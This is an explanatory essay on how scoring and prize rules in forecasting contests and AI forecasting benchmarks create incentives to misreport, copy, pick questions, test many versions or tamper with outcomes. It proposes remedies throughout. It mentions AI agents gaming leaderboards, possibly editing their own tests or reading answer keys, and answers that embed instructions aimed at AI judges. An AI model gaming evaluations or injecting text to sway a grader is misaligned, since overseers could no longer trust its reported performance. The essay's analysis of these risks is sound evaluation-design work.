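where Sᵢ is one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls with their score relative to the others. The chances always add up to 1. Since a forecaster cannot change the others' scores, she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and a proper score makes honesty the way to do that.

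The table shows the first forecaster's chance of winning when she believes 0.8 and her rival reports 0.9.

| Her report | Highest score wins | ELF, if the event happens | ELF, if it does not | ELF, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.20 | 0.485 | 0.585 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 0.485 |

Dividing each forecaster's score by the total instead reintroduces the problem. In another example from the same paper, a forecaster believes the probability is 0.5 and her rival reports 1. If their chances of winning are proportional to their scores, she has a 71% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 74% chance if she reports 0.8. The total is smaller if the event does not happen, so each of her points is a larger share of it, and she can give up some points in that case to score more if the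 event happens.

Under ELF, however, accuracy has little effect on who wins. If the true probability is 0.8, the first forecaster has it exactly right but wins only 50.5% of the time. In the 100-day weather example, the informed forecaster would beat the base-rate forecaster only 58% of the time on a single day's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other lottery that rewards honest reporting gives the better forecaster a higher chance of winning, provided the lottery treats contestants alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one.

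### Lotteries over many events

Averaging the ELF odds over many events leaves the informed forecaster's chance of winning at 58%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 100 days, the informed forecaster then beats the base-rate forecaster about 95% of the time.

With many contestants, this takes far more events. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always certain and always wrong. She has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery, while each of the others has almost 1%. After 100 events she expects to have won two, but at least one of the 99 has probably won four.

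Frongillo and colleagues propose a single lottery at the end instead. Each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to exp(η × total score), where η controls how strongly the lottery favours high scores. When η is below 1/4, they prove that a forecaster whose report is more than 4η from her belief could always improve her chance of winning by moving her report closer to it. A small η therefore guarantees near-honesty but requires more events to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

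If η is 0.01, reports should stay within 0.04 of beliefs. The informed forecaster then beats one base-rate rival about 54% of the time over 100 days and 96% over 2,000. Separate lotteries are clearly better for two contestants, but the single lottery works well with large fields. Against 99 base-rate rivals, the informed forecaster would have a 95% chance of winning after about 4,700 days.

The next table applies the published formulas to larger contests. It shows how many events are enough to guarantee a 95% chance that the winner's mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

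| Rule | 100 contestants | 1,000 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| One lottery per event, original proof | 16 million | 2.1 billion |
| One lottery per event, improved proof (2021) | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Single weighted lottery (2021) | 170,000 | 210,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and many contests would need far fewer events. But real tournaments often have only a few hundred questions, so an organiser with a large field cannot expect a lottery to pick the best forecaster reliably. The organiser could hold a qualifying round and then run the lottery among a few finalists, although the qualifying round would itself reward rank.

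Both multi-event methods also assume that events are independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that elections and knockout tournaments violate this assumption. In a tournament, for example, an early upset changes the odds of every later match. When events are correlated, Averaged ELF still gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly, but it can't be made to identify the best forecaster reliably. If 100 questions all depend on the same coin toss, the organiser has only one outcome to learn from.

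*WOMAC* (2025) shows that a contest can avoid the problem without a lottery if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. Under certain assumptions about what the contestants know, honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by misreporting if the others are honest. In the example with reports of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the contestant whose report matches the true probability would win. Organisers know the true probabilities of simulated events, though not of elections, so this method is practical for some tests of AI systems.

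### Prize rules in practice

Lotteries remain rare, according to Monroe and colleagues. The most common alternative to a single winner is a cut-off. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the project's commercial successor, ranks forecasters on leaderboards and recruits some of the best as superforecasters. A cut-off encourages the same misreporting as a top prize, but in different people. Forecasters just below it gain by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe, and those comfortably above it gain by reporting more moderate ones.

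Paying in proportion to score removes this incentive if each point is worth a fixed amount. This is harder with a fixed prize pool, because dividing the pool by the total score causes the distortion described above. The ELF formula solves the problem if the organiser pays out the shares as cash instead of holding a lottery, but skill then adds little to the payment. With $10,000 and 100 contestants, if everyone except the informed forecaster reported the base rate, the informed forecaster would earn $116 and the others just under $100 each.

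Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has run cash tournaments in which it adds up each forecaster's scores relative to the other participants, squares the total, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring gives more of the money to the best forecasters, but it also rewards variance, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance.

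The distortion is small for strong forecasters. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, the crowd says 0.6, and her score is the difference between their Brier scores. (Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.) She maximises the expected square of her total score by reporting 0.803 if she expects a lead of 20 points from her other questions, or 0.84 if she expects a lead of only 2. Someone with an expected total near zero has the most reason to gamble, because they have nothing to lose from a bad result.

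| Prize rule | Example | Remaining incentive to misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for the top few | Kaggle, 2017 | Strong: extremise when behind, moderate when well ahead |
| Status above a cut-off | Good Judgment Project | Strong near the cut-off, weak elsewhere |
| Share of the pool by squared total | Metaculus | Weak for high totals, stronger near zero |
| Share of the pool by the ELF formula | No major contest | None, but little reward for skill |
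| ELF lottery | No major contest | None, but the winner is mostly luck unless there are many events |

These rules affect only how honestly contestants report on a given set of questions. Forecasters can also raise their total score by skipping questions or copying the crowd's forecasts, and any reward for relative performance gives contestants a reason to mislead their rivals.

### AI leaderboards

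A leaderboard can create the same incentives without a prize if the top model gets most of the press coverage and customers. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, records forecasts on a blockchain before the outcomes are known, so developers can't change them later, and computes the scores automatically. It describes its scores as incentive compatible because they are proper. That is true for a developer who wants the best expected score, but one who wants to be first can still have a reason to submit exaggerated forecasts, which secure records don't prevent.

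AI systems may be especially exposed to this problem because many of them learn from similar data and give similar forecasts. In an extreme case, suppose ten agents all know that 20 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. If all ten report 0.7, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of first place. If one developer makes its agent report 0.71 every time instead, that agent wins outright whenever at least 15 of the events happen, a 42% chance. The change worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Real agents' forecasts differ more, so the gain would be smaller, but the developer can apply the change to every forecast with one line of code.

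A lottery is little help with a leaderboard, because the organiser cannot randomise whom journalists and customers notice. The organiser can instead make first place less important, for example by publishing each model's score difference from a fixed baseline with a margin of error, and listing models in the same band when the data cannot separate them. Some incentive to game the score would remain at the edges of the bands, but a difference of 0.0001 would no longer produce a sole winner.

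Organisers can also keep the standings hidden until all forecasts are in. A sponsor that wants to reward developers with money or computing time can give a fixed amount for each point of improvement over the baseline. A developer in tenth place then has the same reason to report honestly as the one in first.

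## Deciding which questions, forecasts and attempts count

Most forecasting sites let people choose their questions, so even under a proper score, a forecaster can improve her average without forecasting any better by picking questions she expects to score well on.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a forecaster should avoid to protect her average Brier score. If she knows the true probability p and reports it honestly, her expected score is p(1 − p). If her average so far is 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, any question with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.9 will on average make it worse. A question with a true probability of 0.3, for example, has an expected score of 0.21 even if she forecasts it perfectly, so she should skip it.

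Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 is sure to hurt her, because it scores worse than 0.09 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.4, for example, scores 0.16 if the event does not happen and 0.36 if it does. She therefore has most reason to avoid the uncertain questions, which are often the ones people most want answered.

Scoring her lead over the crowd doesn't solve this if the site averages the leads. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows it won't happen, correcting the crowd earns her a lead of only 0.05² = 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters have average leads of 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster would lower her average by sharing what she knows.

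Proper scores can also reward dishonesty when one answer determines the next question, as Ling and Manek show in *Scoring Rules for Adaptive Multi-stage Questions*. For example, a test might follow a stated confidence below 0.5 with an easy question and any other confidence with a hard one. A model that is 60% confident but reports 0.49 adds 0.012 to its expected Brier score on the first question, where lower is better. If it expects to score 0.09 on the easy question and 0.25 on the hard one, the false report lowers its expected score on the second question by 0.16.

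### Copying the crowd

A site can add up the leads instead of averaging them, and count a skipped question as 0. Even a small lead then helps, so a forecaster who knows something has a reason to answer. But a forecaster who knows nothing also has a reason to answer, because he can copy the crowd.

Suppose two people forecast 0.2 and 0.6, and a third copies their average, 0.4. If the event happens, the first two have an average Brier score of 0.40 and the copier scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. Either way, the copier beats their average score by 0.04, which is the variance of their forecasts. Over 100 such questions, the copier's lead adds up to 4, more than the total of 3 for an expert who leads by 0.1 on each of 30 questions.

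One of the two researchers, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought copying the community's median forecast could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. Metaculus has since replaced the points system it used then. Copied forecasts also make the community forecast slower to react to news, because they count towards it and the people who submit them seldom update them.

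A site can reduce the reward for copying by comparing forecasters with the median instead of the mean. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes such a rule. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median score belongs to the median forecast, so copying that forecast gets a relative score of 0. However, the site displays a consensus based on the most recent 40% of forecasts, while the median includes old ones. When there is news, a forecaster can copy the fresher consensus and beat the median without knowing anything about the question.

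### Adding accounts that lose on purpose

A forecaster can also increase her lead by making the comparison group worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who uses puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Suppose ten people all forecast an event's true probability, 0.7, so each has a Peer score of 0. If one of them adds five fake accounts that forecast 0.1, each of the ten can expect to gain about 37 points. The cheater's rivals gain as much as she does, so the trick works best on questions that few other people answer.

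A median is harder to move with puppets. In this example, ten of the fifteen accounts still forecast 0.7, so the median doesn't change and she gains nothing. Puppets have no effect on a fixed comparison, such as always forecasting 50%, but that comparison gives someone who copies the crowd full credit for the crowd's knowledge.

Many organisers allow only one account per person, but this is hard to enforce online. Checking the identity of prize winners will not catch extra accounts that someone runs to lose on purpose, because those accounts never claim a prize.

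### When early answers distort the score

When a question stays open for months, the score has to combine forecasts made at different times. Good Judgment Open averages a forecaster's daily lead over the days she had a forecast, then multiplies that average by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had one. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this rule, as it stood in 2021, was improper because only the days up to closing counted when a question closed early.

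In one example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year and resolves No. The forecaster reports a probability r for the first two weeks and 0 after that.

- If the event happens, those two weeks are her whole record, and her penalty is (1 − r)².
- If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of her record, and her penalty is (2/52)r².

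Her expected penalty is therefore

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.74. Reporting her true belief of 0.1 gives an expected penalty of 0.081, while reporting 0.74 gives 0.026. An early Yes makes the first two weeks count 26 times as much as a late No does, so she does best by preparing for the early Yes.

Longer questions create even stronger incentives to misreport. The same paper considers an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and gives 99.86% as the best report. That figure seems to be a mistake, since the method in the proof gives 88%, but even 88% is far above 1%.

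The remedy is to divide by the question's planned length, however early it resolves. The first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is 0.1. Metaculus does this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as 0. Forecasters who were right are sometimes surprised by how few points they get, but without the zeros they would have a reason to exaggerate.

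It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has fixed its rule. Its FAQ, last updated in August 2023, still multiplies by the participation rate and doesn't define "possible days". If those days end when the question closes, the flaw remains. The relative score was still in use in 2025, when a student quoted in Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge* credited one question with over half of his total.

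The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem and that its professional superforecasters use a platform with a proper rule. It had raised the flaw during the US government's forecasting tournament, but other participants voted not to correct it. That tournament supplied much of the evidence that pushing a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 1 makes it more accurate. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's run and none afterwards, a forecaster gets the best expected score under the flawed rule by reporting 75%. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore come from the rule, although Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect is small.

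### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy closes some gaps and leaves others open.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for everyone | Skipping hard questions | Careless or copied answers; choosing which contests to enter |
| Filling gaps with the crowd's forecast | Skipping hard questions; copying by hand | No reward for being first to answer |
| Filling gaps with 50% | Skipping, since an honest forecaster never expects to do worse than 50% | Penalises people who were simply absent |
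| Scoring against others at the same moment | Waiting until the answer is nearly known | Puppet accounts; keeping information from rivals |
| Sums instead of averages | Skipping questions with a small expected lead | Copying; rewards for volume |
| One account per person | Puppet accounts, if the organiser can check | Groups of friends who cooperate |
| Scoring at an undisclosed time | Updating only when it counts | More luck in each score |

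The organiser should draw the undisclosed time from the whole planned life of the question, and count the question as 0 if it has already resolved by then. If the organiser draws only from the days before resolution, a question that resolves Yes early again gives its first days too much weight.

Metaculus combines several of these remedies. It ranks tournament participants by the sum of their Peer scores, counts skipped questions as 0, and gives less weight to questions that are closely related to others. It averages each score over the question's planned life, so a forecaster who expects to beat the others has reason to start early. On many tournament questions, the site also hides the community forecast at first. For some contests Metaculus uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, usually when it reveals the community forecast.

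Under these rules, forecasters can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. A forecaster who says 50% when better-informed rivals correctly say 90% loses about 37 points on average, so he has a reason to skip topics on which he expects others to know more. Peer scores also discourage people from sharing information. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about writing fewer comments over time because sharing brought no benefit.

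Summed scores also reward participation, which can make a rank look more impressive than it is. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. An organiser can avoid this confusion by publishing both ranks and the number of questions each forecaster answered.

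### Market prices in AI forecasting tests

AI forecasting tests face the same problems, and the answer to a question that has already resolved may also be in the model's training data or on a web page it finds. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with regularly updated questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, does not let new models answer old questions.

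Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On the main leaderboard, which allows tools and other aids, the organisers show entrants the market's forecast for each market question, taken about ten days before the deadline.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in 2025 that several models copied the market's forecast. GPT-4.5, then the best model on the leaderboard, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. It scored well because markets are accurate, so its score was weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

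The organisers therefore kept a second leaderboard for models without tools or market forecasts. But Bastani and colleagues point out that future models may look up prices without being told to, in which case leaving the price out of the prompt will not help.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, proposes the simple alternative of publishing the score that a copier would get. The table shows scores on the market questions in August 2026, using ForecastBench's Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores about 50.

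| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to entrants, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The price raised the scores of the organisers' own models by about 16 points, but the models would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than copying the price would have. Without the score for copying as a comparison, a reader might take an index of 68 as evidence of skill.

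Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. The calculation uses the market price on the day of the deadline, although the article describes it as the price the forecasters were given. The deadline price was about ten days newer and more accurate, so it was a harder standard than copying the given price.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

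New models answer different questions from old ones, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier set. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who agrees with the market gets an adjusted score of 0 whether the question is easy or hard. For data-series questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

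This reduces the advantage of choosing which questions to answer but doesn't eliminate it. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, which leaves a forecaster little room to beat it. A skilled entrant could raise its average lead by answering only the other questions. ForecastBench prevents this by requiring answers to 95% of the questions and entering a forecast of 50% for any left unanswered.

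A leaderboard that adds questions as they resolve can also favour forecasters who overstate the chance of an event. Suppose it includes 100 questions about events that each have a 10% chance of happening within five years, with that chance spread evenly over the period. After one year, about two have resolved Yes and none has resolved No. On those two, a forecaster who said 20% throughout has a Brier score of 0.64, which is better than the 0.81 of one who correctly said 10%. The honest forecaster takes the lead only when the deadlines pass and the remaining questions resolve No. By August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in 2024 had resolved. To avoid this bias, the organiser can wait for each question's scheduled deadline before counting it.

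In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in overall accuracy. Cassi's system was the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The two groups answered different questions, and the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

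The published index can also mislead readers who compare dates. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which had become harder. Before conversion to the index, their lead over the market was the same on both dates.

### FutureEval's direct comparison

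Metaculus does not need such an adjustment because it gives people and bots the same new questions. Metaculus (2026) renamed its AI benchmark FutureEval in February. It includes a leaderboard of models that all use the same prompt, tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, and a comparison with professional forecasters.

The bots have little opportunity to copy. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) reports that each question in the first tournament stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted. By spring 2026 the window had shrunk to an hour and a half, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. A bot with web access may still find a market price for a similar event, so a copier's score would be useful here too.

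The choice between total and average scores also made a large difference in the spring tournament. Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their total scores on 297 questions. One bot that answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Metaculus chose totals because a bot can easily get a high average on a few questions by luck. This is sensible, but totals also penalise a good bot that was offline for part of the season.

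The table shows how far a team of ten professionals led a team of leading bots, in points per question.

| Season | Professionals' lead | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the four best individual forecasters in the summer were still professionals. The bots have clearly caught up a great deal since 2025, but the results can't establish that the two teams are equal. In spring, for example, the margin of error ranged from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

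### Publishing the best of several attempts

A developer who can't choose the questions may still be able to choose which results people see. Sempere and Lawsen point out that human forecasters can do this too, by entering contests on several sites and publicising only their best results.

We can use FutureEval's spring results to estimate the gain from luck. A typical leading bot's average score had a standard error of about 2 points. Suppose a developer privately enters several equally good versions of a bot and publishes only the best score. The table shows how far that score should exceed the versions' true quality, assuming luck follows a bell curve.

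| Versions tested | Expected gain if their luck is independent | Expected gain if their scores have a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The last column is more realistic, because versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Even in that column, the gain from ten versions is larger than the professionals' lead over the bots in either 2026 season. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a developer limited to ten entries could still get much of it.

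The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and argued that developers who can test many versions and disclose only the best have an unfair advantage. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that other developers could test unreleased models too. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated the versions as equally good, when the one a developer picks may really be better.

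If the versions' true quality varies as much as their luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real and half is luck. The developer has found a better model, but its published score is too high. As with tournament winners, the remedy is to score the chosen version only on votes or questions that come after it was chosen.

ForecastBench lets teams enter anonymously, so a team could submit several systems and put its name only to the most successful. But the anonymous entries stay in the published data, so analysts can adjust for the number of entries. When Dominus did so, none of the 527 entries demonstrably beat the market. Only two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, passed a test that ignored the number of entries. Chance could explain both results, because about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of those could be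 expected to pass by luck.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve separate treatment because other people had named them before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as a benchmark before any outcome was known. It is much less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out for ranking high on largely the same questions. Only later questions can test that system fairly.

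Metaculus takes this precaution when it forms its bot team. It picks the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals do not answer, then compares the two teams on the questions they share. But developers may change their bots during the season, so a bot's total can combine the results of several versions. To certify one version, an organiser should require the developer to register and freeze it before the first question opens, and should publish the results of every registered version, including any the developer later withdraws.

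## Protecting the outcomes and the grading

A frozen forecaster that answers a fixed set of questions can still raise its score by changing the outcomes or misleading the grader. A proper score doesn't protect against either, because it rewards a forecast for matching whatever the grader records.

### Forecasts that change the event

If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Suppose that publishing a forecast r gives an event the probability p = 0.2 + 0.6r. Only a forecast of 0.5 then matches the event's probability. The expected Brier score is still (r − p)² + p(1 − p), but the forecaster can now change the second term because p depends on r.

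| Forecast | Resulting probability | Cost of misreporting | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. A forecast of 0 or 1 makes the event easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the misreport worsens it. The log score reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The best-scoring reports under it are about 0.17 and 0.83, which produce probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70.

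Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. If an event's probability is 0.21 + 0.3r, where r is the reported forecast, the honest forecast is 0.3, because reporting 0.3 makes the probability 0.3. But the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0.15, which makes the probability 0.255.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast influences the event it predicts, under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring report almost never matches the probability it produces. The inaccuracy of a small misreport lowers the expected score only in proportion to the square of the misreport, while the change in the event's predictability is usually proportional to the misreport itself, so some misreport nearly always scores better than an accurate report.

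For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the maximum strength of the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with a rule whose penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the forecast. In the first example, such a rule can limit the error to 0.05. The forecaster reports 0.625, and the probability becomes 0.575. But the rule penalizes a small misreport near 2/3 about seven times as much as the same misreport near 1/2, and limiting the error to 0.01 raises that ratio to about 22,000. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has penalties this uneven, so a model trained on one might learn little about forecasts near 1/2.

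For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a version of the Brier score, the average distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.10.

Even an honest forecast can do harm when more than one forecast would be self-fulfilling. In one example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all self-fulfilling. Under the formula in that example, the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one about 95% likely.

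The simplest remedy is to let no one who could act on the forecast see it until the event is over. If the forecast has to be public, a developer can train the model to match the outcomes its last forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing them. In the first example, forecasts starting at 0.8 would move to 0.68, 0.61 and 0.56, and approach 0.5. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prices in such a market end up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight.

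### Forecasts that guide a decision

Forecasts can also change which event gets tested. Suppose an adviser knows that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 10%. The client adopts the plan with the higher forecast and can score only that forecast. An honest adviser expects a Brier score of 0.24. An adviser who gives plan A only 5% gets plan B adopted and expects a better score of 0.09.

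*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews earlier work showing that an adviser will report honestly if the client sometimes picks a plan at random, with every plan having some chance, but the client must then occasionally adopt a bad plan. The paper instead proposes a zero-sum contest in which the client scores each adviser's lead over a rival. Both advisers face the same uncertainty about whichever plan the client adopts, so neither gains by steering the client towards a more predictable plan. This assumes that the advisers do not collude.

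### Tampering with the event or its record

A forecaster may also be able to interfere directly, like the manager who can delay her own project. The best-documented cases come from prediction markets, where a false record can be worth a lot of money.

In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded two strange spikes. The prediction market Polymarket used that station alone to settle bets on the city's daily maximum temperature. According to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), the reading rose about 4°C in 12 minutes on 6 April, reached 22.5°C and then returned to normal. A similar spike followed on 15 April. No neighbouring station recorded anything comparable. One user made about $34,000 from the two spikes.

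The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering. Euronews (2026) said the story that somebody had used a hair dryer was unverified. ANJ, the French gambling regulator, said only that sensors "may have been hacked" and reported that Paris prosecutors had opened an investigation in May (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). The evidence for tampering is strong, but these reports do not establish who did it or how.

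In an earlier case, a record was confirmed to be false. Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. The rules, as given in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, counted the town as captured if any part of one intersection was red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The rules also ignored any later loss of control.

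Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the intersection turned red shortly before the market closed, and that the change was gone by the next morning, after Polymarket had paid the winners. Users had put $1.3 million into the market. The Institute for the Study of War confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that somebody had made an unauthorised edit that night. The statement did not mention betting, so the motive for the edit is unconfirmed.

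### Fake evidence

Someone who cannot change an outcome may still profit by misleading the people who forecast it. In July 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. According to an account quoted by Sempere and Lawsen, a share on the betting site PredictIt that would pay $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. Anyone who bought at the lowest price and sold at the end of the day made 11% without waiting for the election.

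Delphi Analytica denied setting out to manipulate betting markets, according to Metro Times' *Analysis casts doubt on Kid Rock's Senate race lead* (2017). A political scientist who studied the case thought trolling the press was probably the main motive.

The problem returned in August 2026, when a firm called Median Strategies withdrew all its published polls. PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reported that it was still unclear who ran the firm or why they had released fake data. The prediction market Kalshi argued that the fakes had tested how well its markets respond to real information, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026).

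Some misleading polls use real respondents. In *A troubling trend of fake polls*, Morris describes a pollster that admitted moving respondents from one candidate to another whose campaign had paid it about $1,500. The favoured candidate got 10% of the vote.

Fake evidence also distorts scores that use a market price as a benchmark. If Stabenow's true chance was 78%, a fall in the price to 63 cents worsened the market's expected Brier score by 0.15², or about 0.02. A forecaster who ignored the poll would have gained that much over the market. An organiser can reduce this effect by averaging the price over several weeks.

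### Writing questions that are hard to manipulate

These cases suggest several rules for question writers.

**Outcomes should come from several independent sources.** If Polymarket had used the median of three Paris stations, a cheat would have had to heat two sensors. Each source must make its own measurements, since three websites that copy one sensor count as one source. After the second spike, Polymarket moved its Paris bets to another airport, Le Bourget, but Ta Nea notes that critics objected because it still relied on a single data provider. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi now uses The Weather Company's data to verify some weather markets. A second source would still be useful there.

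**Averages are safer to use than momentary readings.** A 4°C spike that lasts 12 minutes raises an hourly average by at most 0.8°C, so a question about the hourly average would have been much harder to manipulate than one about the day's highest reading.

Questions should be resolved from the final record. If the Myrnohrad question had required the map to show the same thing a day later, the false edit would not have counted. The think tank now adds a note to its map when the day's changes are final, so question writers can require resolvers to wait for that note. They should also specify in advance what happens if sources disagree or a publisher corrects its record.

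**People who can influence an outcome should not be able to win anything from the question about it.** This includes those who maintain the sensor, draw the map or take part in the event. ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* warns that betting can give people a financial reason to cause harm, such as sabotage in sport or violence in a conflict. Excluding these people requires identity checks, which the regulator found missing at Polymarket. An excluded insider could still tip off a friend.

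**Limiting the gain from any one question reduces the incentive to tamper.** Tampering is worthwhile if the gain, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the expense and risk. One trader in the Paris market made 180 times the stake on the second spike. Under the Brier score, nobody can gain more than 1 point on a question. Under the log score, a cheat gains 4.6 points over the crowd by forecasting 99% for an event the crowd puts at 1% and then making it happen.

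The same rules apply when an AI agent forecasts whether its own work will succeed. The evaluator should run the final tests on a copy that the agent cannot change and keep the answer key where the agent cannot read it.

### How answers can mislead an AI judge

When a language model marks the answers, its verdict becomes the outcome. An answer can gain marks through the confident style that many raters like, irrelevant detail, or text addressed to the judge. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that people have already found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in conference submissions.

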